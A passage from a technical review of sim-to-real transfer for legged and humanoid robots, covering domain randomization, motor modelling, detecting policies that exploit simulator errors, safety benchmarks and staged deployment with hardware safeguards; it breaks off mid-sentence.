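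Sometimes researchers learn what to vary in simulation only after the real robot fails. In *HuMBLE* (2026), a humanoid learned to walk with stiff ankles. This caused no trouble in simulation, but the real robot often stumbled when a foot landed at an unexpected angle. The researchers then added random bumps to the simulated ground, but still started training on a flat floor so that the policy could learn a natural walking style first.

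### Randomizing what the camera sees

Visual randomization is usually traced to Tobin, Fong and colleagues' *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), although the paper mentions an earlier drone policy that Sadeghi and Levine trained in varied simulated scenes. Tobin's team trained a neural network to locate an object on a table from a single webcam image. Every training image had different lights and textures, up to ten irrelevant objects, and a slightly different camera position and angle. The textures were random colours, gradients and checks, with no attempt at realism. If the colour of the table changes in every image, the network can't use it as a cue.

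The network's average error was about 1.5 centimetres on 480 real images, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres in simulation. That was accurate enough to guide a robot's grasps in a cluttered scene. But the simulated table always had the same height, so the network would probably have misjudged positions on a taller table.

Current systems randomize much more of the simulation. *VIRAL* (2025) randomizes lighting, materials, camera settings, image quality and sensor delays, and also matches the simulated cameras and hands to the real ones. Its training used up to 64 graphics processors, and runs with little computing power often failed. The resulting policy, trained without real data, had a Unitree G1 humanoid walk between tables, putting down and picking up objects, for up to 54 cycles. *GeoLoco* (2026) randomly changes the simulated ground's material to keep a walking policy from relying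 on simulator artifacts.

*VLK* (2026) measured the benefit of randomization on a task in which a simulated G1 walks to a named object under changing light and camera settings. Without randomization in training, it succeeded 41% of the time. Randomizing only the camera raised this to 48%, only the lighting to 87%, and both to 90%. The test used the same kinds of change as the training, so these figures don't measure how much randomization helps on a real robot. On a real robot, the controller trained with both reached the object in 39 of 40 attempts and picked up boxes from raised surfaces in 24 of 40. The researchers had trained it on 3D scans of the same rooms, so the realism of the simulation probably also contributed to these results.

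### Measuring the motors

System identification can correct some of the errors that randomization leaves in every version of the simulator, as long as someone knows what to measure. In *Booster Lab*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured the torque-speed curve of each type of motor in the Booster T1 humanoid. (This is not the Chen of the video simulator and LIBERO studies.) They used the bend in each curve, where torque starts to drop quickly, to set the simulator's torque and speed limits. The knee joint's limits are 60 newton-metres and 12.57 radians per second.

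This choice is conservative because the real motor can deliver its full torque at any speed up to the bend, so the simulated motor never exceeds the measured curve. A policy therefore can't learn to rely on the kind of impossible torque that ruined the one-legged robot's front flip. But the policy also can't use speeds beyond the bend, which the real motor could reach with less torque. The fixed limits also leave out battery sag.

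The team also calculated the effect of rotor inertia at each joint:

$$J_{\text{joint}} = N^2 J_{\text{rotor}}$$

N is the gear ratio and J_rotor is the rotor's inertia. TOCABI's gears have a 100:1 ratio, so each rotor's inertia is multiplied by 10,000 at the joint.

After these measurements, the team still randomized ground friction, trunk mass, joint stiffness and damping, and terrain roughness. The real T1 ran at up to two metres per second and stayed upright when the team hit it with a swinging or falling 10-kilogram ball released from 1.3 metres. Its hip and knee movements closely resembled those in simulation. The team did not train a policy without the measured values, so we can't tell how much the measurements contributed.

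### Learning a motor model from recordings

Some motors are too complicated to describe with a few measured numbers. Each actuator in the ANYmal robot has a spring and several layers of software that add delays. An earlier hand-written model of this type of actuator had nearly a hundred parameters.

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, replaced the equations for joint torque with a small neural network. The network predicts the torque from a joint's speed and its distance from the target angle, both now and at two moments in the previous 20 milliseconds. They collected training data by having the robot move its feet up and down at many different speeds while people pushed it. Because all 12 actuators are identical, less than four minutes of movement produced over a million samples.

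On held-back data, the network's torque error was 0.74 newton-metres, compared with 3.55 for a model of an ideal motor that responds instantly. On movements made by the trained walking policies, the network's error rose to 0.97, as we would expect from the selection argument, but it was still far below the ideal model's error of 5.74.

Policies trained with the ideal motor fell before completing one step on the real robot, with their legs shaking violently. So did policies trained with a hand-written model that the team had spent more than a week tuning. With policies trained using the learned model, ANYmal ran at 1.5 metres per second, 25% faster than its previous record. Those policies kept working for more than three months, even with one actuator replaced by a version whose spring was three times stiffer.

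The team thinks poorly modelled delays caused the shaking, which would normally make it an ordinary mismatch. Learned motor models remain useful for newer robots. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) reports serious difficulty transferring a four-legged robot's policy until the researchers added a learned motor model.

#### Contact-UAN

The 2019 method needs measurements of the torque at each joint, which many humanoids can't provide. Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Contact-UAN*, avoid this by comparing movements. They record the real robot's commands and motion, replay the same commands in the simulator, and train a network to adjust the commands until the simulated motion matches the recording:

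$$\min_\mu\ \mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert f(s,a) - f_{\text{sim}}\big(s,\ a + \mu(o)\big)\right\rVert^2\right]$$

Here f gives the real robot's next state and f_sim gives the simulator's. The command is a, and μ is the learned correction, which depends on recent joint readings o. New policies train with the correction switched on but run on the robot without it.

The replay has to start with the right forces under the feet. In a simulator with soft contact, a standing robot's feet sink slightly into the floor, and raising the robot by two millimetres halves the supporting force. If the replay starts at the wrong height, the network learns to compensate for that error instead of for the motors. The team trained other networks to estimate the right starting position from the robot's own sensors. With this change, policies lasted 20 seconds without a fall in 96.7% of runs in a simulated test,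 up from 49.8%.

The team trained the correction on 6.5 minutes of walking by a real G1, and then used it to train policies for other tasks:

| Task on the real robot | Without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Running at up to 2.5 m/s | Similar speed | 20% less torque |
| Running at 3 m/s | Overheating protection stopped the run after a few seconds | Ran at 3.13 m/s |
| Pulling with a set force | Larger errors | 43% smaller errors |
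| Jumping as high as possible | Failed on landing | Landed stably |

If torque fell by 20% throughout the run, heat in the motor windings would fall by 36%. The correction doesn't model temperature, so the cooler running was a by-product of using less torque.

The jumping result comes closest to demonstrating an exploit. Both policies worked on the robot after learning to copy a recorded jump. The uncorrected policy failed on landing only after further training for height. Fey and colleagues call this "consistent with" exploitation of the motor model, which seems fair. They don't report running the failed policy in the corrected simulator, which would have been a good test of the repair.

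In this comparison, only the policies without the correction trained with randomized robot properties. Some of their extra torque may therefore have come from the cautious behavior that randomization produces, rather than from errors in the motor model.

### Can a simulator be too realistic?

Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that strict realism can keep a policy from learning. Several of them work at Apptronik, which makes the Apollo humanoid. They also say that measurements tuned for one simulator may not suit another, so a company that has spent months on one can find it too expensive to try others.

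Their other argument concerns large robots. Early in training, a policy tries random joint targets. A heavy robot needs stiff joint control to hold itself up, so even a small random change in the target can demand all the torque the motor has. If we scale a robot's size by a factor c, the required stiffness K and the available torque grow roughly as

$$K_p \propto c^4, \qquad \tau_{\max} \propto c^3$$

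Doubling a robot's size makes its joints 16 times stiffer but its motors only eight times stronger, so the same random change in a joint target uses twice the share of the motor's torque. With realistic stiffness, the robot keeps hitting its torque limits and learns little. Lowering the stiffness makes learning easier, but the policy then transfers badly.

Their remedy uses two simulators. In the first, Apollo has soft joint control and no joint friction, delays, or limits on torque and speed. While one policy learns to walk there, a separate network learns to predict the robot's next pose. A new policy then trains in the second, accurate simulator and is rewarded for matching the predicted poses. Its motor commands can differ from the first policy's, and only this new policy runs on the real robot.

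This should remove exploits that need the first simulator's unlimited torque, because the second policy has to produce the motion with realistic motors. It wouldn't remove exploits of errors in the second simulator. Morgenstein and colleagues used the method on Apollo but did not compare it with training in the accurate simulator from the start, so its advantage is unproven.

In the navigation experiments, the small network did better without sliding if it had first trained with sliding. This is some independent evidence that an unrealistic simulator can be a good place to start training, as long as training doesn't end there.

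### Rewards written by language models

Choosing rewards and ranges takes a lot of expert time, and a language model can do some of the work. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024; a different Ma from the one who studied peg insertion) built *DrEureka* on an earlier system, Eureka. In Eureka, a language model writes several reward functions as code, the system trains a policy with each, and the model uses the scores to revise the best one.

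Those scores come from the simulator, where a policy can often score higher by overworking its motors. The search therefore tends to favour rewards that don't penalize high torque. The DrEureka team changed the language model's instructions to request terms for stability, smoothness and other desirable behaviour. The model could then balance the safety terms against the rest of the reward, so an engineer didn't have to add them afterwards. The team reports that each part of the system was essential in its tests.

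The instruction changes what the language model proposes, but the system still chooses among the proposals by simulated task score. A proposal may therefore win because its torque penalty is weak.

DrEureka also chooses the ranges for domain randomization. It changes one simulator setting at a time and records the values at which the first trained policy still works. The language model then decides which settings to vary, and how widely, within these limits. The limits reflect what the policy can tolerate, not the real robot's properties, and they can't include a setting that the simulator lacks.

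On a real Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, the resulting policies walked 34% faster and 20% farther than policies trained with a reward and ranges that people designed. The system also trained a Go1 to balance for minutes on a yoga ball. Language models have improved a lot since 2024, so these results probably understate what the approach could achieve now. A better model might write better penalties, but finding an effect that the simulator leaves out would still require data from the robot.

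### Robots that work without further tuning

Many policies now go straight from simulation to a real robot. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes ten of the company's humanoids walking with the same neural network and no individual adjustments. Figure trained the network in a few hours on thousands of simulated robots with different physical properties. On the real robots, a fast controller also measures and corrects the motors' torque, so training on varied robots doesn't fully explain the successful transfer.

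Camera-based policies have also transferred from simulation to real robots. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) describes a humanoid that trained only in simulation. It opens many kinds of real doors, and does so up to 31.7% faster than people controlling the same robot remotely. *FetchMan* (2026) also runs on a real humanoid without training on real data.

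In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects this approach to win. He compares robotics with language models, which first learned by imitation and then became more reliable through reinforcement learning. He thinks robots will follow the same path, using conventional simulators built from real scenes. The successes above support him, but the comparison is weakened by the fact that a physics simulator may reward a movement that no robot can make, whereas a program that checks a mathematical answer can be exactly right.

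Reports of successful transfer also tend to leave out measurements that would show the harm from an exploit. Figure's announcement doesn't include fall rates, motor temperatures, energy use, signs of wear or how long the robots walked. Figure did include power consumption in the reward, which may have helped. But a robot can walk convincingly for several minutes before it overheats, as the Go2 did after 19 minutes. The G1 trained without Contact-UAN's correction also ran at nearly the right speed up to 2.5 metres per second, and the researchers saw its extra effort only when they logged the joint torques.

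## How can an exploit be detected before the robot is put to work?

Before running the repair test, an engineer has to identify a suspected simulator error to fix. Several checks can find one, and it makes sense to run the easiest first. Searching the logs of simulated runs takes almost no effort, and rerunning a policy with different solver settings takes a little computing time. Rebuilding the task in a second simulator takes more work. Matched trials on a real robot take the most, and they also put the robot at risk.

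### Searching the logs

Watching videos of a policy is a poor substitute for reading its logs. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PhySA*, asked four vision-language models to rate how good a simulated humanoid's movement looked in about 100 clips. All four tended to rate jerkier clips higher, and the correlation between joint acceleration and rating averaged 0.66. The clips came from only two training methods, so the models may have been reacting to some other difference between the methods. People may be better judges, but they would still miss the split-second contact faults that SimuGuard looks for.

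The log should record every joint's torque, speed and position at each physics step, along with all contacts. Four calculations then cover most of the impossible behaviour described so far:

| What to calculate | Suspicious result | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Energy gained, minus work done by the motors | A gain that the motors didn't supply | Something outside the robot pushed it |
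| Deepest overlap between solid bodies | An overlap larger than the clearance between the parts | A soft contact model, which needs some overlap to produce force |
| Torque, compared with the motor's limit at that speed | Points above the motor's curve | An outdated or badly measured curve |
| Command reversals per second | A rate close to the fastest the policy can produce | A reward that doesn't penalize effort |

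The energy check uses the fact that friction and damping can only remove energy. Apart from small numerical errors, the simulated bodies should therefore satisfy

$$\Delta E \le h \sum_t \sum_j \tau_j\,\dot q_j + W_{\text{ext}}$$

E is the total energy of motion, height and compressed springs, h is the length of a physics step, and W_ext is the work done by anything outside the simulated bodies. The sum is of torque times speed over all joints and steps. If the can that left the RoboTwin basket at 22 metres per second weighed 300 grams, it gained about 73 joules although no motor did any work on it.

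The torque check has to take speed into account. Suppose a motor can deliver 40 newton-metres at standstill and none at 20 radians per second, with the limit falling linearly in between. At 15 radians per second its limit is 10 newton-metres, so a torque of 30 newton-metres is impossible even though it is below the motor's maximum. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checks simulated arms against a fixed cap of 87 newton-metres per joint, which would miss this kind of error.

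Rapid reversals are weaker evidence of an exploit, since switching between full power in opposite directions can be the best strategy even with perfect physics. Fu and colleagues found a policy whose legs kept moving while the robot stayed within three millimetres of its starting point. The policy had trained on a reward written by Eureka, the system DrEureka builds on, and was collecting a bonus for staying upright. The odd behaviour shows up in the log, but it was caused by a badly chosen reward rather than a simulator error.

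Mechanical power, which is torque times speed, is also a poor guide to overheating. In one of Fu and colleagues' comparisons, the simulated joints moved 35% more slowly and mechanical power fell by 43%, but overall torque rose by 6%. Real motors would probably have produced about 12% more heat, because heat grows with the square of torque.

Averages can hide brief faults. In LIBERO runs that broke a force limit, Fan and colleagues found that the longest period above the limit typically lasted a single control step. The height of these peaks is uncertain because MuJoCo calculates contact only once per step, so the log is more reliable for locating possible faults than for estimating how hard a real impact would be. A clean log doesn't rule out an exploit, because it can't include effects the simulator never calculates, such as a drop in battery voltage.

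### Changing the time step and contact settings

A real physical effect shouldn't depend on the length of the simulator's time step. If changing the time step changes a policy's score a lot, the score probably depends on a numerical error.

A simulated robot might travel 10 metres with a time step of four milliseconds, 7 metres with two milliseconds and 5.5 metres with one. Each halving removes half as much distance as the one before, so the distance approaches 4 metres as the time step shrinks. The other 6 metres in the first run came from the error introduced by the four-millisecond time step. A gait that doesn't exploit this error might cover 4.2, 4.1 and 4.05 metres at the same three settings.

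The policy must keep issuing commands at the same rate during this test. Otherwise its reaction time also changes, and slower reactions could cause a drop in score. A useful second test is to change the integration rule, for example from explicit to semi-implicit Euler.

Contact settings are harder to interpret. Real floors differ in softness, so a policy that fails on a slightly softer simulated floor may have an ordinary weakness rather than an exploit. More computation also doesn't always make a simulation more accurate, as the extra solver iterations in the SimuGuard stress test showed.

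Fu and colleagues varied the simulation time step while studying PhySA, a training method that adjusts the penalties on a simulated humanoid's movements when progress stalls. The MuJoCo simulator normally calculated the robot's motion every three milliseconds. When they retrained with steps of about 17 milliseconds and the same command rate, joint acceleration rose almost fivefold.

The paper presents this as a test of the integrator, but the test changed the length of the time step and kept the same integration rule. It also used newly trained policies, so the result doesn't show whether the original policy relied on short time steps. The paper attributes the increase to longer time steps no longer averaging out brief spikes in the contact forces. If so, part of the increase may reflect noisier calculations rather than a rougher gait.

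### Running the policy in another simulator

*Sim-to-sim transfer* means running a policy in a simulator other than the one it trained in. Singh's audit of the learned ANYmal simulator used this method to expose policies that had looked almost perfect in training but fell constantly in MuJoCo.

Qiu, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization*, trained a robot arm to pick up mugs by the handle. Training used PhysX. They then ran the same policy in Newton, a different physics engine, and on a real Franka arm:

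| Mug position | PhysX | Newton | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 93.2% | 85.4–90.0% | 8 of 10 |
| Upside down | 94.2% | 85.2–87.8% | 8 of 10 |

Most of the extra failures in Newton were empty grasps, in which the gripper closed without grasping the handle. Empty grasps rose from about 6% of attempts to between 10% and 14%.

Besides changing the physics engine, the Newton version used simplified shapes for the fingers and handle and randomly varied the gripper's starting height by a few centimetres. Once both fingers touched the handle, a standard routine lifted the mug. The test therefore covers how the policy approaches and closes on the handle, but it can't reveal an exploit that helps during the lift, such as a mug sticking to the gripper.

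Even if only the engine had changed, the drop would not show which engine was right. An error in PhysX that helps the policy could produce the same scores as an error in Newton that hurts it. The real trials don't settle the question, because eight successes out of ten give a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 94%, and camera errors also affected the real robot. A better way to decide is to find the moment when the two simulated runs start to differ, then measure the contact at that moment on real parts.

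Similar scores in two simulators don't rule out an exploit, since both may omit the same physical effect. For example, a policy that overworks its motors will score equally well in any simulator that doesn't model motor heat.

When a gain shrinks in a second simulator, it is also worth repeating the original test before attributing the drop to the change of simulator. In Fu and colleagues' main MuJoCo run, PhySA reduced joint acceleration by 59.5% compared with an earlier method. That figure came from a single training run, and three new runs in MuJoCo gave an average reduction of 7.2%, which could be due to chance. When they moved the same humanoid and task to IsaacLab, which uses a different engine, the reduction was only 2.2%. Making the smoothness term 50 to 60 times stronger left it at about 1%. The drop between simulators may not mean that the gain depended on MuJoCo, because there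 may have been little gain in MuJoCo either.

### Comparing matched runs in simulation and reality

The most direct check is to run the same policy from the same starting positions in simulation and on the robot. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) does this with the SO-101, a 3D-printed arm whose parts cost about $120 to $150, on tasks that include putting objects in a bin and placing one object between two others.

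Hickok tested five policies on 45 layouts. He matched the positions of the real objects to the simulated ones by projecting the simulated objects' outlines onto the real camera's view of the table. Four of the policies are vision-language-action models trained on demonstrations that people recorded in the simulator. The fifth is an agent in which a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, writes code to move the arm, and Galaxea 0.5, one of the other four policies, does the grasping.

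| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the robot | Succeeded only in simulation | Succeeded only on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 of 45 | 29 of 45 | 10 | 1 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 of 45 | 24 of 45 | 11 | 5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 of 45 | 11 of 45 | 17 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 22 of 45 | 8 of 45 | 15 | 1 |
| MolmoAct2-SO101 | 11 of 45 | 7 of 45 | 4 | 0 |

Success rates were 9 to 31 percentage points higher in simulation than on the robot. Among the paired episodes, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only on the robot. If the two settings had been equally difficult, these 67 disagreements should have split roughly evenly. Pairing also identifies the 57 episodes to investigate, which comparing overall success rates would not.

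Hickok found a likely cause for many of them. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, and an episode failed if the bin moved more than half an inch. GR00T put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of nine real ones. Many of the larger objects were also simulated at only 0.7 to 0.9 times their real size. The real room was new to the policies, unlike the simulated setting, so physics can't explain the whole gap.

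None of this shows that the policies exploited the simulator. The four learned policies copied demonstrations, so they were never rewarded for relying on the heavy bin. But the people who recorded the demonstrations may have bumped the bin without consequences, and the policies could have copied that. Rerunning the policies with a lighter simulated bin would show how much their success depended on its weight.

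Comparing success rates in simulation and on the robot tests the simulator only if the same policy runs in both. In another experiment, Hickok trained one policy on real demonstrations and a second on half as much simulated data. Over 906 matched episodes, the first succeeded 61% of the time on the robot and the second 45% in simulation. This made the simulator look pessimistic, but the gap could have come from the difference between the policies.

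#### Why the ranking can survive

The simulator ranked the five policies in the same order as the real robot, despite its optimism. If r is a policy's real success rate and b is the amount by which the simulator overestimates it, policy 1 beats policy 2 in simulation when

$$(r_1 - r_2) + (b_1 - b_2) > 0$$

A simulator that overestimates two policies equally still gives the correct difference between them. It reverses their order only if it overestimates the worse policy more, by a margin larger than the real difference. On the real robot, Galaxea 0.5 beat GR00T by 29 percentage points. The simulator overestimated GR00T by 18 points more than Galaxea 0.5, which shrank the lead to 11 points in simulation.

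The result is encouraging, since a random ordering would have only a 1 in 120 chance of matching the real one, but it is also a little lucky, because a single real episode separated the bottom two policies. Hickok cites a study with 1,115 real runs in which rankings from SIMPLER, another simulated benchmark, agreed only weakly with those from the real robot. The original Habitat setup also showed a low correlation between simulated and real results. Exploits are a particular threat to the ranking because they can raise one policy's simulated score without raising the others.

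### Why success rates hide harm

Most manipulation benchmarks check only the final position of the objects. If the bottle reaches the shelf, the run counts as a success, even if the arm knocked over a glass on the way. *SafeStage* (2026) therefore splits the success rate into two parts:

$$\text{success} = \text{safe success} + \text{unsafe success}$$

A count of violations alone would be misleading, because a robot that never moves causes no damage. *MANIGUARD* (2026) therefore also reports the violation rate among runs in which the robot touched a relevant object. If a policy touches such an object in only 10 of 100 runs and causes damage in five of those, its overall violation rate is 5%, but its rate among runs with contact is 50%.

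#### SafeVLA-Bench

Fan and colleagues recorded runs from existing simulated benchmarks and checked each one against up to eight safety rules. A run is unsafe if, for example, a contact force exceeds 200 newtons, or the robot moves an unrelated object by more than five millimetres or tilts a carried object by more than 15 degrees. They left out rules that a task requires the robot to break, such as the tilt limit when a bottle has to go into a wine rack.

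They also measure how serious a violation is:

$$d = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{amount over the limit}}{\text{severe level} - \text{limit}}\right)$$

For contact force, the severe level is 400 newtons. A force of 201 newtons scores 0.005, 300 newtons scores 0.5, and 400 newtons or more scores 1. Each run receives the score of its worst violation.

Fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90% of LIBERO runs, but 18% to 28% of their runs were unsafe. On RoboCasa-365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of each policy's successful runs broke at least one rule. More successful policies weren't safer there. Among five tested on the same episodes, success ranged from 43% to 82%, while the share of safe runs stayed between 49% and 52%.

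The exact percentages depend on the limits chosen. Fan and colleagues took the 200-newton limit from a standard for robots that work near people and used it as a rough proxy for damage to objects. Moderate changes to the limits mostly preserved the ranking of policies. In one kitchen task, every successful attempt by every policy broke a rule, which suggests a problem with the task or the rule rather than with any one policy.

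Evidence from hardware is limited. In a small trial with a real SO-101 arm, people labelled videos for two of the eight kinds of violation and found that four of the 26 successful runs were unsafe (15%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 34%).

#### OOPSIEVERSE and DamageSim

Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIEVERSE*, give the robot and every simulated object a health score that starts at 100. Their program, DamageSim, subtracts damage from impacts, crushing, heat and spilled liquid. For mechanical damage, it first combines the contact forces on a part into a load:

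$$L = \alpha F_{\parallel} + \beta F_{\perp}, \qquad \text{damage per step} = \Lambda\,\max(L - L_0,\ 0)$$

F∥ is the force along the direction in which the part accelerates, as in a collision. F⊥ is the remaining force, as when a gripper squeezes an egg without moving it. Damage begins above the threshold L₀, and Λ sets how fast it builds up. The user chooses both values for each material. The formula doesn't include the length of a physics step, so halving the step would roughly double the damage from a steady squeeze unless the user also halved Λ.

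Balaji and colleagues then tested GR00T without further training:

| Simulated task | Completed | Completed without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% |
| Open a single door | 92% | 32% |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% |
| Move an object from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% |

The right-hand column includes only runs with no recorded damage, so even a minor scrape disqualified a run in this test. But damage was often severe, with an average health score of about 51 for opening a single door.

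They also compared two policies on a real Franka arm, which had to put a cereal box on a shelf and pour water near a laptop. One policy learned from demonstrations recorded without damage information. The other learned only from demonstrations in which every object's health had stayed at 95 or above. Each made 20 attempts:

| Training data | Completed | Completed safely | Unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
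| Recorded without damage information | 70% | 5% | 75% |
| Damaging demonstrations removed | 75% | 65% | 15% |

The two policies differed by only one completed attempt, but unsafe attempts fell from 15 to three. This is the clearest evidence here that policies with similar success rates can differ greatly in the harm they cause on a real robot. People judged safety by watching for toppled objects and spills, so the trial can't show whether either policy strained the motors or gears.

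Both teams also used their safety measures for training. Fan and colleagues raised one policy's share of safe runs from 85.0% to an average of 90.8%. But once training rewards a low damage score, a policy can exploit errors in the damage model too. The final check should therefore use a different measure, as the observers in the Franka trial did.

### How many trials can rule out rare damage?

If a policy damages something once in 200 runs, a test of 20 runs has a 90% chance of showing no damage at all. A longer test helps, but slowly. If p is the chance of damage in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence satisfies

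$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 clean runs, the upper limit p is about 1%, so a robot that performs 200 tasks a day could still cause two damaging events daily. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs, and lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000. The one-legged robot did eight flips without breaking another gear, which is compatible with a breakage rate as high as 31% per flip.

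Repeating the same few situations gives less information than the formula suggests. If an engineer runs ten layouts 30 times each and the robot behaves identically every time, the test contains only ten independent trials, and the limit is about 26% instead of 1%.

Simulation makes 30,000 runs practical, but the resulting limit applies only to damage in the simulator. Short runs also miss faults that take time to develop. Three hundred ten-second trials total 50 minutes, but they won't reveal slow overheating like the Go2's if the motors cool down between trials.

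## What should be in place before a learned controller runs on a real robot?

Even a few hundred trials without damage can't rule out rare damage, so engineers should assume in a first deployment that the policy may still do something harmful. They can start where a mistake would do little harm and let the robot do more only when its measurements match the simulation. Protections outside the policy limit the harm from anything the tests missed.

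### Four stages for a walking robot

The example thresholds below are for an invented two-legged robot that weighs 40 kilograms and stands 1.3 metres tall, with its centre of mass 70 centimetres above the floor. Its policy issues 50 commands a second. An engineer would set the real thresholds from the motor data and the simulated logs.

| Stage | What the robot does | Go on if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
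| Hanging | Replays recorded commands with its feet off the floor | Each joint stays within 0.05 radians of a simulated robot hanging the same way, with no more delay than in training | A joint turns the wrong way, hits its end stop or draws far more current than predicted |
| Tethered | Walks at half torque while an overhead line carries a third of its weight | Torque, line load and distance walked match a simulation with the same torque cap and line | A motor stays at its cap for over a tenth of a second, or the line load passes half the robot's weight |
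| Empty area | Walks at full torque | Motor temperatures level off below their limit, and the robot stops within the predicted distance | It falls, a motor comes within 10 °C of its limit, or a protection trips |
| Near people | Walks slowly, with people beyond the distance it could reach by falling | Speed and distance stay within the agreed limits for the whole trial | Someone comes too close, the robot falls, or a protection trips |

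The policy stays off while the robot hangs, because it learned to walk with its feet on the ground. A hanging robot's sensor readings would be unlike those in its training and could lead to violent commands. Replaying recorded commands avoids this risk and still reveals a swapped cable or a slow motor. If training covered delays of up to 20 milliseconds and the real joints take 35 to respond, the simulator needs correcting before the feet touch the floor. The replay reveals little about contact or heat, because a hanging leg carries almost no load.

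Capping the torque can itself make a robot collapse. If normal walking takes up to 60 newton-metres at the knee and the cap is 50, the knee will buckle however good the policy is. The line therefore has to carry some of the weight, and the engineer should test the same cap and upward pull in simulation first.

The tethered stage is also the first chance to see whether a controller exploits errors in the simulated floor. The Open Ant's jittering policies, for example, would probably have reversed torque rapidly, as expected, but moved the robot forward much less than in simulation. A taut tether steadies the robot, so a good result isn't evidence that it can balance. The tether can stay attached but slack for the first full-torque runs.

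Full-torque runs need to last long enough to reveal slow overheating like the Go2's. Even if these runs go well, anyone planning a trial near people should assume that the robot will fall at some point.

That assumption determines how far away people should stand. If the robot walks at speed v, takes t seconds to react to a stop command, brakes at a rate of a, and then topples forward over its full height L, it can reach

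$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a} + L$$

With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 2 metres per second squared, this distance is 2.6 metres at a walking speed of 1.5 metres per second. Slowing to 0.5 metres per second only shortens it to 1.6 metres, because most of the remaining distance is the robot's height. Slower walking cuts the kinetic energy from 45 joules to 5, but a fall from standing releases up to about 275 joules at either speed, so a speed limit does little to protect someone the robot falls on.

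After a failed stage, replaying the recorded commands in the simulator may point to a suspect motor or contact setting for the repair test.

### Limits outside the policy

Some protections should work whatever the policy commands, even if the computer running it crashes. Engineers can build them into the motor electronics or run them on a separate processor.

| Protection | What it limits | What it misses |
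|---|---|---|
| Current or torque limit | How hard a motor can push | Slow overheating below the limit, and the momentum of a moving limb |
| Speed limit | How fast a joint or the whole robot moves | A slow, strong squeeze, or a fall |
| Temperature limit | Heat damage to a motor | Gear damage, and hot spots away from the sensor |
| Watchdog | How long the robot runs without new commands | Harmful commands that arrive on time |
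| Independent stop | Everything the motors do | Gravity, and anything that happens before someone presses the button |

No single limit is enough. For example, a motor might be able to deliver 100 newton-metres briefly but only 30 continuously. A gait that needs a steady 60 stays below the 100 newton-metre torque limit but produces four times as much heat as the motor can shed.

A *watchdog* is a timer that takes over when commands stop arriving. On a balancing robot it has to act quickly, because a robot that nothing corrects tips over like an upside-down pendulum. If the robot starts at rest with a small lean θ₀, the lean after t seconds is about

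$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 \cosh\left(t\sqrt{g/l}\right)$$

where l is the height of the centre of mass. With l at 0.7 metres, the lean grows by less than 3% in 60 milliseconds, the time of three missed commands. In half a second it more than triples. The watchdog could therefore wait for three missed commands, but not for 25.

A safeguard can also cause problems if the policy wasn't trained with it. Aljalbout and colleagues report that many real robots slow gradually to a safe stop when data packets go missing, and that most motor drives enforce hard caps on current and voltage. Simulators rarely include either. A policy might respond to a capped motor by setting more and more distant targets. A limit that changes how the robot responds can also destabilize it, as the filters did in the drone experiments. Engineers can reduce this risk by including the same limits in training, but they then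 have to check that the policy doesn't rely on a limit to correct its behaviour.

Frequent trips are a warning even if the robot keeps working. If the torque cap trips at every step, the real robot may need more torque than the simulated one, and the cap may be hiding the difference. The log should record every trip and the command that caused it.

### Cutting power can cause the harm

An independent stop usually disconnects the motors from their power supply. This is a good last resort for an arm on a fixed base if brakes hold its joints, but a standing humanoid will collapse without power. A draft standard for balancing robots from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) includes this risk in its definition, covering robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power".

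The G1 from the World Humanoid Robot Games fell in early runs when its heat protection stopped the motors. The protection probably saved the motors, but a fall would have endangered anyone running alongside. The team's account contains no evidence that the policy had exploited a simulator error.

A safer design uses two kinds of stop. The ordinary stop makes the robot slow down, crouch and sit before cutting the power. The emergency stop cuts the power immediately, for use when the robot is already out of control or would take too long to sit down. Crouching requires working motors and software, so it can't replace the immediate power cut. During early tests, attaching the robot to an overhead line makes either stop fairly safe.

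European Union law can accommodate this design. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires emergency stops to act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". Where necessary, a stop may also trigger protective movements, which could include a controlled crouch. Manufacturers may use emergency stops only as a backup to other safeguards.

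### Correcting a command before it takes effect

Fixed limits treat a command the same way whether the robot is in an empty hall or a step away from a wall. A *control barrier function* takes the situation into account. The engineer chooses a function h of the robot's state that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. A small program then allows only commands that satisfy

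$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

The robot may approach the edge, but it must move more slowly the closer it gets. If the policy's command meets the condition, the program passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes the nearest command that does. The temperature rule for Olaf's neck has the same form, but it only affected the training reward, so the policy could break the rule and receive a lower reward, whereas a runtime filter replaces any command that would break it.

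Suppose the robot must stay at least half a metre from a wall. If d is its distance from the wall and v is its speed towards it, then h is d − 0.5 and changes at a rate of −v. The condition becomes

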